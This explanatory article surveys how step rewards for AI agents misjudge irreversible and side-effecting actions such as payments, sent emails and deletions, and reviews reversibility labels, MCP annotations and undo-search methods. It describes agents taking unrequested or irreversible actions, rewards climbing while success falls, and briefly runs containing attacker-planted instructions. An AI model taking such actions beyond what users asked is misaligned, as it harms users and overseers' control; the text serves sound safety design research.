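# Scoring irreversible and side-effecting actions in step rewards for AI agents

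## What is a step reward, and which actions cannot be taken back?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as clicking a button on a website or editing a file, and reading the results. Developers can train an agent by giving the whole run one score, based on whether it completed the task, or by scoring each action separately. A step reward is the score for a single action. Most step rewards measure progress towards completing the task. This works well enough for searching and reading, but poorly for the few actions that nobody can take back, such as a payment or an email that its recipient has already read.

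### The agent loop

An AI agent runs in a short loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run something such as a shell command, a web search or a weather lookup. The program runs the call, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again. A single request can set off hundreds of calls, which change files on the machine as they run, so the final message is often a minor part of what the agent has produced.

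A web agent runs the same loop with different observations and actions. In *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a text outline of the page and a screenshot, then clicks, scrolls or types.

### Scoring a run and scoring a step

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, describes the loop in reinforcement learning notation. At turn *t*, the state *s<sub>t</sub>* is the history of everything the agent has seen and done, and the agent picks an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. Its policy, π, gives the probability of picking each possible action in each state. The outcome reward usually arrives only at the end, as a number between 0 and 1 for how well the whole run succeeded.

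In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times and earns a reward for each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that actions that led to high rewards become more probable and the others less so. If the only reward is an outcome reward, a run of thirty actions yields one number, which gives the procedure little information about which actions deserve credit or blame. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as the weakness of outcome rewards. Their strength is that they are simple and scale well wherever a program can check the result.

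A process reward model is a model that produces step rewards. Such models made their name in mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues showed that scoring each step of a solution can work very well. There the score can be the probability that the step is correct. A click on a website has no such plain standard, as Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, point out. If an agent clicks the wrong link, it can press the back button and be where it was, so marking the click "incorrect" tells the trainer very little. Both they and Choudhury score an action by where it leads:

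$$Q(s,a)=\text{average of }\; r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-t}r_T \;\text{ over runs with } s_t=s,\ a_t=a$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at turn *t*, and *Q* is the expected total reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy until the run ends at turn *T*. The discount factor γ is 1 or just below it, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 1 and the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, *Q* is the chance of finishing the task after taking *a* in *s*.

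Choudhury estimates *Q* by having the agent attempt the same task many times, with each attempt called a rollout. For each pair of state and action, the target is the average reward of the rollouts that passed through it. The process reward model then learns to predict these averages, including for states that did not appear in the rollouts.

### What developers use step rewards for

Step rewards can be used to train an agent and to choose among candidate actions as it works. Choudhury tried both on ALFWorld, a text game with household goals such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A small model with 3 billion parameters, trained only on examples, solved 64.9% of the test games. Choudhury then trained it further in rounds, each time collecting new runs, fitting the process reward model to them, and training the agent to score higher under that model. After three rounds, the agent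 solved 88.1%.

At each turn, the agent proposes several actions, the process reward model scores them, and the program executes only the highest-scoring one. With 16 proposals per turn, Choudhury's trained agent reached 91.0%. Kim and colleagues used their own process reward model to guide a search on WebArena-lite, a set of web tasks. Their agent succeeded 10.9 percentage points more often than when GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, scored the actions.

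An outcome reward can also be used to choose, but only among finished runs, where the agent completes the task several times and the best-scoring attempt becomes the answer. This is harmless for a maths problem. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes eight attempts to book a plane ticket. If the airline does not give refunds, the user is left with every booking the agent made, and picking the best one afterwards does not help, so the choice has to be made before the agent books.

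These scores are not trustworthy on their own. In one of Choudhury's experiments, the process reward kept climbing late in training while the agent's success rate at the game fell from 82% to 70%. Process reward models also don't carry over easily from one field to another. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a task history and asked them to choose between a correct tool call and a plausible but wrong one. Many open models, and many process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing, struggled to get past 55% on average, where guessing gets 50%. Models trained on tool calls did clearly better.

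### Changed, unrequested, irreversible

People discussing risky actions often fail to distinguish three properties. An action may change the state of the world. The change may be a side effect, meaning that it was not part of the task. The change may also be irreversible, meaning that the agent cannot restore the previous state with the access it has.

Side effects and irreversibility have long been discussed together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes how a designer who writes an objective for one task and leaves out the rest of the environment in effect tells the agent that the rest does not matter. Its example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes the problem of getting agents to minimise effects unrelated to their main objectives, "especially those that are irreversible or difficult to reverse".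 Breaking a vase is both unrequested and irreversible, which may be part of why people confuse the two ideas.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to distinguish side effects from irreversible actions. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase, so breaking it would be an irreversible side effect. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which is also irreversible but isn't a side effect, because the task requires it. A ban on all irreversible actions would therefore prevent the agent from making an omelette, even if the user wanted one.

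A side effect can also be reversible. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, list reversibility as one of seven properties of a side effect, along with others such as severity and frequency. Their example of a reversible side effect is a mark on a wall, which someone can paint over, though the robot that made it may need help. For an agent, a stricter test is more useful, which counts an action as reversible only if the agent can undo it with its own access. By this test, deleting a file that only an administrator can restore from a backup is irreversible, because the agent has to take its next step without the file.

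Some irreversible actions are compensable: nobody can bring back the earlier state exactly, but someone can make the change good at a cost. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give the example of a booked ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee. An action that changes nothing, such as reading an order history, can be neither a side effect nor irreversible. For actions that do change something, the combinations look like this:

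| | The user asked for the change | Nobody asked for the change |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent can restore the old state** | File edit: the agent corrects a typo in a report and keeps the old version. | File edit: while it is there, the agent also reformats the other pages, and keeps the old version. |
| **Irreversible, but compensable** | Purchase: the agent buys the headphones on the user's list, and the shop takes returns for a fee. | Purchase: the agent adds a paid warranty to the headphones, which the user can cancel for a fee. |
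| **Irreversible, with no remedy** | Sent message: the agent emails a sealed bid to a client, as instructed. | Deletion: to free disk space, the agent deletes a folder with the only copies of some photographs. |

People who grade agents worry about unwanted warranties. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that users will forgive a rounded price but not a warranty they never wanted.

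The table's rows are less certain than its columns. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, since the agent can send a correction. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) count it among the actions that nobody can take back. They draw the line "by consequence, not by mechanism". The mailbox has only gained a message, but people have read it. Each view is probably right for some emails, since a correction repairs a wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked salary list. How reversible a file edit is can also depend on circumstances. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes of reversibility and note that restoring a saved copy can erase work that a colleague has added since.

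### One printer cartridge

Suppose an agent must reorder one printer cartridge. It finds the printer's model number on an old invoice, searches the shop, puts a cartridge in the cart and goes to the checkout. So far it has only read pages and made a change that one more click would undo. The last step is to click "Place order". Kovalenko and Redchych, whose test tools include an online shop, also draw the line here. They class adding to the cart as an ordinary write and placing the order, which makes a payment, as destructive.

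Some numbers, invented for illustration, make the case easier to follow:

- A correct order is worth 1.
- A wrong order costs 8. The user has to pay return postage and perhaps a fee, and cannot print in the meantime.
- If the agent clicks straight away, the chance of a wrong order is 5%.
- If the agent first reviews the cart, the chance falls to 1%.

The harm to expect from a tool call is the chance that the call is wrong multiplied by the cost if it is. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding whether an agent should run a call directly, check it first or ask, uses this same product, with the cost on a scale from 0 to 1. For the cartridge, clicking straight away carries an expected loss of 0.05 × 8 = 0.40, and clicking after a review carries 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. Adding in the value of the correct orders gives

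$$0.95\times 1-0.05\times 8=0.55 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99\times 1-0.01\times 8=0.91.$$

The review adds 0.36 to the reward, minus any penalty for the extra step. Almost all of that gain comes from preventing wrong orders, and only 0.04 comes from additional correct ones.

Clicking "Place order" is irreversible, but whether it is a mistake depends on what is in the cart. With the right printer cartridge in the cart, the click does exactly what the user asked for. The same click buys something nobody requested if the cart holds a cartridge for a similar printer model or a forgotten second item. A list of dangerous buttons can therefore mark the click as one that deserves care, but it can't show whether this particular order is wrong.

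### Why a proof is different

A model that writes a false line in a mathematical proof can delete it and try again from the line before. The mistake uses some computing time but changes nothing outside the text. Zhai and colleagues split an agent's state into its context and the state of the world. The context is the text the agent has accumulated, and the program can always return it to an earlier point by cutting off the end. The state of the world can go back only in part, depending on what the agent has done to it. A proof exists only in the context, but an order is also recorded in the shop's database and on the user's card statement, and the goods will soon be in a delivery van. Deleting the order from the agent's context changes none of these.

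Choudhury also stresses that the result of adding a line to a proof is known in advance, whereas an agent on a website cannot fully predict how the site will respond. An item may go out of stock, for example, or the shop may fill in an old delivery address. For some clicks, the agent also cannot safely find out what will happen by trying them.

Training an agent on such steps raises two questions. How should a step reward score the "Place order" click, when hasty and careful clicks both usually finish the task and differ mostly in how often they end in an expensive mistake? Where can the label for that score come from? Choudhury's averages need many runs through the same action. In a text game, those runs take only computing time. In a live shop, a hundred runs through a hasty "Place order" would deliver about ninety-five correct cartridges and five wrong ones to a user who wanted only one.

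## Why does a reward for progress misjudge irreversible actions?

A step reward for progress can be wrong because the model that produces it estimates progress poorly. But even if every action's score were the exact chance of completing the task after it, the score would still misjudge a click on "Place order", because that chance doesn't account for the harm done by a failed attempt.

### What two progress scores measure

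AgentPRM, the process reward model of Xi and colleagues, combines two quantities, which they call promise and progress. Promise is the familiar *Q(s,a)*, the outcome reward to expect after an action. Progress is the difference between *Q* and the value of the state itself:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here *V(s)* is the average of *Q* over the actions the agent might take in *s*, weighted by their probability. A positive *A* means the action is better than the agent's average action in *s*. Xi and colleagues added progress because an agent guided by promise alone explores too little. Their example is an agent that has to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the comment box, but the task can't succeed without that step. In training, they penalise the model for errors in both *Q* and the change in *Q* from one step to the next.

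Neither quantity has a term for harm. The outcome reward is never below 0, so an agent receives 0 whether it buys the wrong cartridge or gives up on the search page. Under this reward, an agent should click "Place order" if there is any chance that the order is right. If a wrong order instead carries the loss of 8 from the cartridge example, ordering is better than giving up only if the chance that the order is right is more than 8/9, or about 89%.

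WEB-SHEPHERD, the process reward model of Kim and colleagues, works from a checklist. The model first turns the user's instruction into a handful of subgoals. For each proposed action, it then judges whether each subgoal is done ("Yes"), partly done ("In Progress") or not done ("No"). The score is

$$r=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[P_l(\text{Yes})+0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\big]$$

where *L* is the number of subgoals and *P<sub>l</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to each answer for subgoal *l*. The final score is the average over several such judgements, and it also lies between 0 and 1.

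Suppose the checklist for the cartridge has four items: find the printer's model number, find the matching cartridge, put it in the cart, and place the order. Clicking "Place order" completes the list and can score 1. Opening the cart to review it leaves the last item undone, so it scores 0.75, or 0.875 if the model counts the review as partial progress. Adding "check the cart" to the list would fix this case, but someone has to think of adding it, and Kim and colleagues deliberately keep their checklists coarse.

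The paper warns that web agents could submit unauthorised forms or change a user's data, and it recommends permission controls, limits on what an agent may execute, and human oversight. These safeguards are separate from the score, whose grading instructions cover only progress on the task.

A reward can give a purchase a low score for reasons unrelated to money. *Representing Web Applications As Knowledge Graphs* (Chandrasekharuni, 2024) describes a program that maps a website by trying its functions and scores each action between −1 and 1. Reaching the checkout scores high because it reveals new functions, but reaching the "Thank you" page after a purchase scores low because nothing is left to explore.

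Some step rewards penalize mistakes. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a training method for agents that work from images, rewards each increase in progress and subtracts the value of one average subgoal for every erroneous action. With four equal subgoals, an agent that fills the cart and stops would earn 0.75. Placing a correct order would raise the total to 1, and placing a wrong one would lower it to 0.5 if the checks catch the error. This is better than treating a wrong order as no worse than no order, but ordering still raises the expected reward whenever the agent is more than 50% sure the order is correct. The penalty depends on the number of subgoals in the task, not on how much damage the action does.

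### Where the back button works

Xi and colleagues' point about the back button holds for many clicks. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) divides the state of a website into a temporary part, such as the scroll position and open tabs, and a persistent part, such as server data and browser cookies. Scrolling, opening a menu and following a link usually change only the temporary part. If one of these actions is a mistake, the agent loses a step or two and its chance of success stays about the same, so a progress score handles the mistake well.

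The argument fails once an action changes the persistent part. After a wrong order, the back button may bring up the checkout page again, but the order is still in the shop's database. Deleting an item or submitting a form can have the same result. Adding a cartridge to the cart is an in-between case. The back button returns the agent to the product page but leaves the cartridge in the cart, and the agent needs a different click to remove it. The type of request the browser sends is a rough guide to which part changed. GET requests usually just fetch data, whereas POST, PUT, DELETE and PATCH requests usually change it.

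Tree-search methods for web agents try one action, see where it leads, and return to try another. According to Dihan and colleagues, earlier methods assumed that every action was reversible. Their own method treats a destructive action, one that changes persistent state, as a "point of no return". Once the agent has taken it, the search drops all earlier pages and starts again from the current one. The method also considers each candidate action's type alongside its reward score, trying safe actions early and delaying destructive ones.

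On 155 web tasks, plain tree search solved 51.6%. Adding a faster way to backtrack and restarting the search after destructive actions did not change that figure. Choosing actions by type as well as by score raised it to 58.7%. The same rule also determines when the agent may declare itself finished, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from delaying destructive actions. Success rates also don't measure how many unwanted changes the agent made.

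### Order now or review first?

In the cartridge example, a hasty order is right 95% of the time and a reviewed order 99% of the time. Suppose the review takes one step and the discount factor is 0.95 per step. The discount applies to everything after the review, including any loss.

| | Order now | Review, then order |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress only** | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 |
| **With the loss of 8** | 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 | 0.95 × (0.99 − 0.01 × 8) = 0.86 |

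Ordering immediately scores slightly higher than reviewing first on progress alone, but much lower once the loss is included. Including the loss also reverses the sign of AgentPRM's progress term for both actions. If the agent orders immediately half the time and reviews first half the time, *V* is 0.945 without the loss, so ordering immediately gets a progress value of +0.005 and reviewing gets −0.005. With the loss, *V* is 0.707 and the two values become −0.157 and +0.157. Training on the values that omit the loss would slowly teach the agent to skip the review.

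At this discount, the reversal occurs whenever the loss from a wrong order exceeds about 0.23, or about a quarter of what a correct order is worth, so the loss can be much smaller than 8.

The ranking is less stable when the reward counts only progress. If the discount factor is above 0.96, reviewing scores higher even without the loss. But even with no discounting, it leads by only 0.04, which comes from additional correct orders, and a penalty of 0.05 for the extra step would reverse the ranking again.

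Three separate things produce this misjudgement, and a developer can fix any one of them while leaving the others in place.

### The success check ignores extra changes

A success check may test only whether the requested change is there. In Kim and colleagues' web experiments, a task counts as a success if the final state meets the task's condition. If the condition is that the order contains the right cartridge, an order that also includes an unrequested warranty passes. If the shop ticks the warranty box by default, unticking it takes an extra step, so with a discount of 0.95 the order with the warranty scores 1 and the order without it scores 0.95.

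This is easy to miss when testing a check. For their training data, Kim and colleagues had annotators write a program for each task to judge whether a run succeeded. An automatic test confirmed that each program accepted a human expert's run, and project managers reviewed the programs by hand. The automatic test catches programs that are too strict but not ones that are too lenient, because it never tries them on a bad run.

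Estimating progress more accurately won't fix how the reward judges irreversible actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) relates step rewards for reasoning to potential-based reward shaping, in which an agent is rewarded at each step for the change in some measure of progress. Without discounting, these changes add up to the difference between the measure at the end of the run and at the start. The intermediate values cancel out, so the best policy under the outcome reward remains the best one. This is normally an advantage, because the extra reward speeds up learning without changing the goal. But if the outcome reward ignores a side effect, such as the loss of a warranty, the step reward ignores it too.

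### Extra steps cost reward

A discount is a mild penalty for extra steps, and some training methods use much stronger ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGPO*, train web agents with a step reward that includes the ratio

$$R_{\text{subgoal}}=\frac{\text{fewest steps the task could take}}{\text{steps taken so far}+\text{fewest steps still needed}}$$

They multiply this ratio by a factor between 2 and 5 and subtract 1.0 whenever the agent returns to a state it has already visited. Suppose the shortest route to an order takes 10 steps, and the agent spends 2 more on opening the cart and going back to the checkout. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.83, which lowers the reward by between 0.33 and 0.83 after the multiplication. Returning to the checkout could lower it by another 1.0.

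Shorter runs are often better. On 50 shopping tasks on Taobao, a Chinese online shop, the full training cut the average number of steps from 14.28 to 8.66 and raised the success rate from 36.7% to 78.6%. Most of the change came from a first stage of supervised training, which alone brought the agent to 9.73 steps and 70.3%. Many of the steps the agent dropped were probably wasted, such as going round in circles. Chen and colleagues counted redundant steps, but they didn't measure whether the agent had also stopped checking its work.

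*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler score. A model gives each proposed action a 1 if it fits what is on the screen, isn't redundant and is useful for progress, and a 0 otherwise. Reviewing a cart that the agent filled itself could easily count as redundant. Even if the review gets a 1, "Place order" probably does too. Training compares candidate actions from the same state, so equal scores don't train the agent to prefer the review.

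Process reward models can also undervalue a check by mistake. Kim and colleagues found that failing to predict an action's effect was one of their model's three most common errors. For example, the model gave a low score to a scroll that would have brought the needed information into view. The benefit of reviewing a cart also comes a step later, when the agent corrects the order or goes ahead with more confidence.

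### Averages hide rare, large losses

Even if the reward includes the loss, the labels may not reflect it. Suppose a developer uses 16 rollouts to estimate the value of ordering now, and the true value is 0.55. There is a 44% chance that none of the 16 orders goes wrong, which makes the estimate 1.00. With one wrong order the estimate is 0.44, and with two it is −0.13. If an action causes a disaster once in a thousand runs, there is about a 98% chance that 16 rollouts will include no disaster, however bad the disaster is.

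Some labelling rules ignore bad runs. Xi and colleagues compare their method with an older one that runs 16 rollouts after each action and labels the action 1 if any of them succeeds. Under this rule, opening the checkout page would get a 1 even if 15 of the 16 rollouts bought the wrong cartridge. Their own method instead estimates values from successive predictions along each run, but a wrong purchase still gets the same outcome reward as any other failure.

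Even without sampling error, the average loss can be the same for a rare large loss and a frequent small one. A 5% chance of losing 8 and a 40% chance of losing 1 both have an average loss of 0.4, but a user might accept only the second. Developers who share that preference need a measure that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

### Would a complete outcome check be enough?

The problem lies partly in the outcome check rather than in measuring progress. If the check failed every run with an unrequested change, an accurate estimate of success would take those changes into account. Suppose that 5% of hasty orders contain the wrong cartridge and another 5% contain an unwanted warranty, while reviewed orders still go wrong only 1% of the time. With the stricter check, ordering immediately scores 0.90 and reviewing first scores 0.94, so a reward for progress alone would favor reviewing.

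Researchers could build such a check for websites they control. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) pairs each of its test websites with a hidden record of what the agent's clicks do, such as starring a software project or creating an issue. The paper uses this record to study things like exploration and efficiency, but a program could also compare it with the changes the user asked for and fail any run that made other changes. This is harder on a live shop, because outsiders don't have access to its database. Some unrequested changes are also normal, such as a new entry in the order history, so someone has to decide which ones count. The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues is one attempt to judge this from recorded runs.

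If a check can only pass or fail a run, even a complete one gives the same score of 0 for a wrong cartridge, an unwanted warranty and an abandoned search. The agent would still have no reason to give up rather than make a risky purchase. Penalties for extra steps would also continue to discourage the review, and a small set of rollouts would miss rare disasters.

An outcome check also comes too late in a live shop, as with Kim and colleagues' plane tickets, but not when the agent trains in a copy of the shop, which the developer can reset.

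## How can one tell, before a tool call, whether it can be undone?

An agent can place a wrong order in a resettable copy of a shop and learn from it, but in a live shop the "Place order" call has to be recognised as hard to undo before it runs. People can label each tool in advance, a program can search for a sequence of calls that would reverse the action, or a model can learn from past runs which changes are never undone.

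### The hints that tools already carry

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server program offers tools and the agent's client program calls them. Server authors can attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool, stating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive or only add something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed system (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Any annotation left out defaults to the worst case, though clients vary in how strictly they honour these defaults.

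The specification calls the annotations hints because a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. When developers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". As a compromise, they decided that clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol's developer reference, *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. Any guarantee has to come from network controls or a sandbox.

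Even an accurate hint about whether a tool is destructive doesn't show whether the agent can undo a call. A tool that moves files to the trash is arguably destructive, but the agent can restore the files. A tool that sends email only adds a message, so its author can truthfully mark it as non-destructive, even though the agent can't undo the email's effect once the recipient has read it.

### Classes of reversibility

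Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what they do to the state of the world:

- **Idempotent:** the action changes nothing, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible:** a second action exactly cancels the first, as deleting a newly created file does.
- **Compensable:** no action cancels it exactly, but a further one leads to an acceptable state.
- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment.

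The name "idempotent" is confusing because programmers usually use it for an action that is safe to repeat, such as deleting a file. MCP's hint of the same name also has this meaning.

Zhai and colleagues use these classes to derive what happens when an action turns out to conflict with what the user wants. An idempotent action leaves nothing to undo, and a reversible one takes a single inverse action to undo. Repairing a compensable action always uses some resources, and after an irreversible action the agent can no longer satisfy the request in full. These consequences follow from the definitions and aren't empirical findings, but they imply that even a better planner or model can't avoid them once the call has run.

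They also tested how useful such labels are. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the user changed the request after the agent had taken a compensable action that conflicted with the change. An agent that used the labels to go back only as far as the first conflict discarded 0.78 earlier steps per run. Starting from scratch discarded 11.41 and gave about the same quality, 3.17 out of 5 against 3.07. The tools came already labeled with their classes, so the experiment doesn't test whether anyone can assign them correctly.

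Waghmare and Sufi try to do that for real tools. Their Reversibility Classes are:

- **R0, no effect:** the call changes nothing outside the agent.
- **R1, restorable:** the agent can put the earlier state back exactly.
- **R2, compensable:** a known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost that one can know in advance.
- **R3, hard to recover:** recovery takes a human, an outside process or open-ended effort. Changes to access rights and credentials belong here.
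- **R4, irreversible:** the call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate.

Under the suggested policy, an agent takes R0 actions on its own, notifies the user after R1 actions, and asks before R2 actions unless it has a pre-approved budget. It asks before every R3 action and never takes an R4 action on its own.

A tool call can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. A version history or a copy made before the call must contain the full earlier state. The agent must already have the access to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log that lists every old value can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

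The class also depends on the call's arguments, since the same database tool can read a table or empty it. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect. An ordered list of rules can then lower the class for particular arguments, and the first matching rule applies. Each rule has to describe a narrow form of call that is known to be safe. It isn't enough that a query lacks the word "DELETE" or begins with "SELECT", because a "SELECT" query can call a function that writes. A call with several effects gets the highest of their classes, and a tool that the registry doesn't list gets R4.

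An operator can lower an action's class with a documented reason. For instance, the operator can save a copy of a private file before every edit, which makes the edit R1. If the save fails, the original class applies. An operator cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, with 333 in R0, 115 in R4, and only 49 in R1 and R2 together. They drafted it with AI assistance and still describe the entries as drafts. Their program passed all 738 tests of its argument rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the tests show only that the program follows them.

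To compare the registry with MCP's own hints, they translated the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, other tools that reach the outside world became R4, remaining destructive tools became R3, and all others became R1, so no tool could be R2. Of the 481 tools whose hints they could verify, 118 got a different class from the registry's. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33, including ten tools that are irreversible according to the registry but marked read-only by their servers. Under a rule of asking the user about every tool classed R2 or higher, the user would be asked about 41 tools based on the hints but not the registry, and about 20 based on the registry but not the hints. It remains open which class is correct for each tool.

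Sufi, one of the two authors, also reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings equalled the registry's for 75, or 51%. It would be wrong to read this as the registry's accuracy, for three reasons:

- The ratings aren't a correct answer to mark the registry against. For 139 of the 148, Sufi approved ratings that an AI had proposed, in batches, and at least one proposal overlooked that a browser tool could write to a file.
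- The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, and these are rare in the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the agreement to about 74%.
- Many differences came from unsettled definitions, such as whether someone outside might notice a change or who is allowed to repair it.

Sufi agreed with the ratings of 28 of the 34 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4, but only one of the 31 in R1. He rated the other 30 higher. The ends of the scale look fairly stable, but he rarely agreed that the agent could exactly restore what a tool had changed.

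Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two benchmarks, and counted the calls at which a policy would have stopped to ask for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their policy would have stopped 1,904 times, about 1.6 per run. A simpler policy that asks before every write would have stopped 1,895 times. Using the classes therefore did not reduce interruptions, presumably because nearly all the writes in these tasks fell in R2 or above.

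The other runs contained instructions planted by an attacker. In 29 of them, the researchers could tie the attack's success to a particular call. Their policy would have stopped all 29, while asking before every write would have stopped 18. The difference came entirely from treating a web page request as a possible leak of data the agent had read earlier, since the policy's count fell to 18 when it treated such requests as ordinary reads. These were replayed recordings, with no user to approve or refuse a call, so they can't show how much harm the policy would have prevented.

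### Searching for a way back

Each time an agent proposes a call that changes something, the program in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a way to undo it, rather than relying on a label that the call is reversible. A domain expert first writes down how each tool's effects relate to those of the other tools. The program also keeps a current record of the state, such as which reservations exist, based on the database and the calls so far. It then searches for tools that would reverse the proposed call and whose conditions for use are met in that state.

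Each step *u* of the reversal gets a score φ(*u*) according to the relation it relies on:

- **Exact inverse:** *w*, the author's confidence in the relation, from 0 to 1.
- **Inverse under a condition:** *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0.
- **Compensation:** *w*(1 − *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the share that is lost, for example to a cancellation fee.
- **Used-up resource or effect on the outside world:** 0, as with a single-use voucher or a sent email.

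The whole sequence π scores as low as its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

If the program finds no complete sequence, or the best one scores below 0.80, it blocks the call and sends a fixed refusal. With a confidence of 0.95, a 10% cancellation fee gives a score of 0.855 and passes, while a 30% fee gives 0.665 and fails. For each refusal, the program logs the step that failed, so a developer can check the reason. However, it never runs the sequence to see if it works, and it can approve a call that nobody can undo if the author forgets to record an outside effect.

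Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, using six models in three domains, with 150 attempted runs for each model-domain combination. Mean task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 for the four weaker models but fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two stronger ones. In retail, it fell for five of the six models, with the largest drop from 0.455 to 0.213. These averages exclude runs that ended in technical errors, including more than half of one model's retail runs.

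The search itself probably did not produce the airline gains. Kang and colleagues also tested a variant that allowed only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this variant blocked nearly every change, but it still raised one small model's reward by 0.087. The full method raised it by 0.080 in a separate run. Perhaps a weak agent scores better whenever something keeps it from making wrong changes.

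The retail losses probably occurred because customers often ask to return or exchange delivered goods, and these were the calls POLAR blocked most often there. It blocked them because it treats them as effects on the outside world. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the number of justified refusals is unknown.

SagaLLM, a system by Chang and Geng (2025), prepares to reverse steps but doesn't block any. According to Kang and colleagues, it generates a compensating action for each step during planning and, if a later step fails, runs these actions in reverse order. Database designers have used this pattern, called a saga, since 1987. It also provides a simple way to label steps: if the planner can't write a compensating action for a step, that step deserves a closer look before it runs.

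### Learning from the order of events

Both earlier approaches need someone to describe every tool. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), by Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, presents a way to learn reversibility from recordings of what agents did instead. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass that falls from a table and shatters is always on the table first and on the floor afterwards. A ball bounces back up, so a recording shows it on the floor before the table about as often as the reverse.

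For two states *s* and *s′*, the quantity to learn is

$$\psi(s\to s')=\frac{\text{expected number of pairs in which } s' \text{ comes after } s}{\text{expected number of pairs of } s \text{ and } s'}$$

*Learning to Undo* (2025) explains that a ψ value near 1 suggests that the change from *s* to *s′* is irreversible, and a value near 0.5 suggests that it is reversible. An action's score is the average of ψ over the states it may lead to. The method takes pairs of moments close together in a recording, shuffles them, and trains a neural network to put them back in order. Nobody has to label the data, because the recording already shows the correct order.

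When an action's score is above a threshold, the agent can either reject it and pick again, or take it and lose a fixed amount of reward. Ferret reports that, with rejection, an agent choosing actions at random balanced a pole on a cart for all 50,000 steps of a test, while standard agents typically managed fewer than 3,000.

The fixed penalty did well in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where a box pushed into a corner stays there. Only about 1% of moves are irreversible, but roughly half of the levels can't be solved without one. The agent with the penalty got stuck less often and still solved nearly all levels, so the penalty didn't stop it from making the irreversible moves it needed.

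For language model agents, the comparison has to use the state of the website or the files, without clocks and logs. If it used the history of everything the agent has seen and done, every step would look irreversible, because that history only grows. The score also depends on how the recorded agents behaved. If none of them ever removed an item from a cart, adding one looks as final as placing the order. The recordings also contain irreversible actions only if someone has already taken them. A related method, which learns a policy for returning to the starting state, also needs practice in the environment.

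| Scheme | Where the label comes from | What it gives | How it treats a purchase with a refund fee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP annotations** | The tool's author | Four yes-or-no hints | No hint covers it | A server can lie |
| **Revisable by Design** | A class assigned to each action | One of four classes | Compensable | The experiments take the classes as given |
| **Reversibility Classes** | A registry and rules on arguments | R0 to R4 | R2, if the cost is limited and known | No independent check of the drafts |
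| **POLAR** | A search through hand-written relations | A score from 0 to 1, with the steps back | A lower score for a larger fee | Nobody runs the steps back to test them |
| **Order of events** | A model trained on recordings | A probability | As reversible, if past agents often returned | It learns past habits, not what is possible |

### A read message, a restored file and a refund

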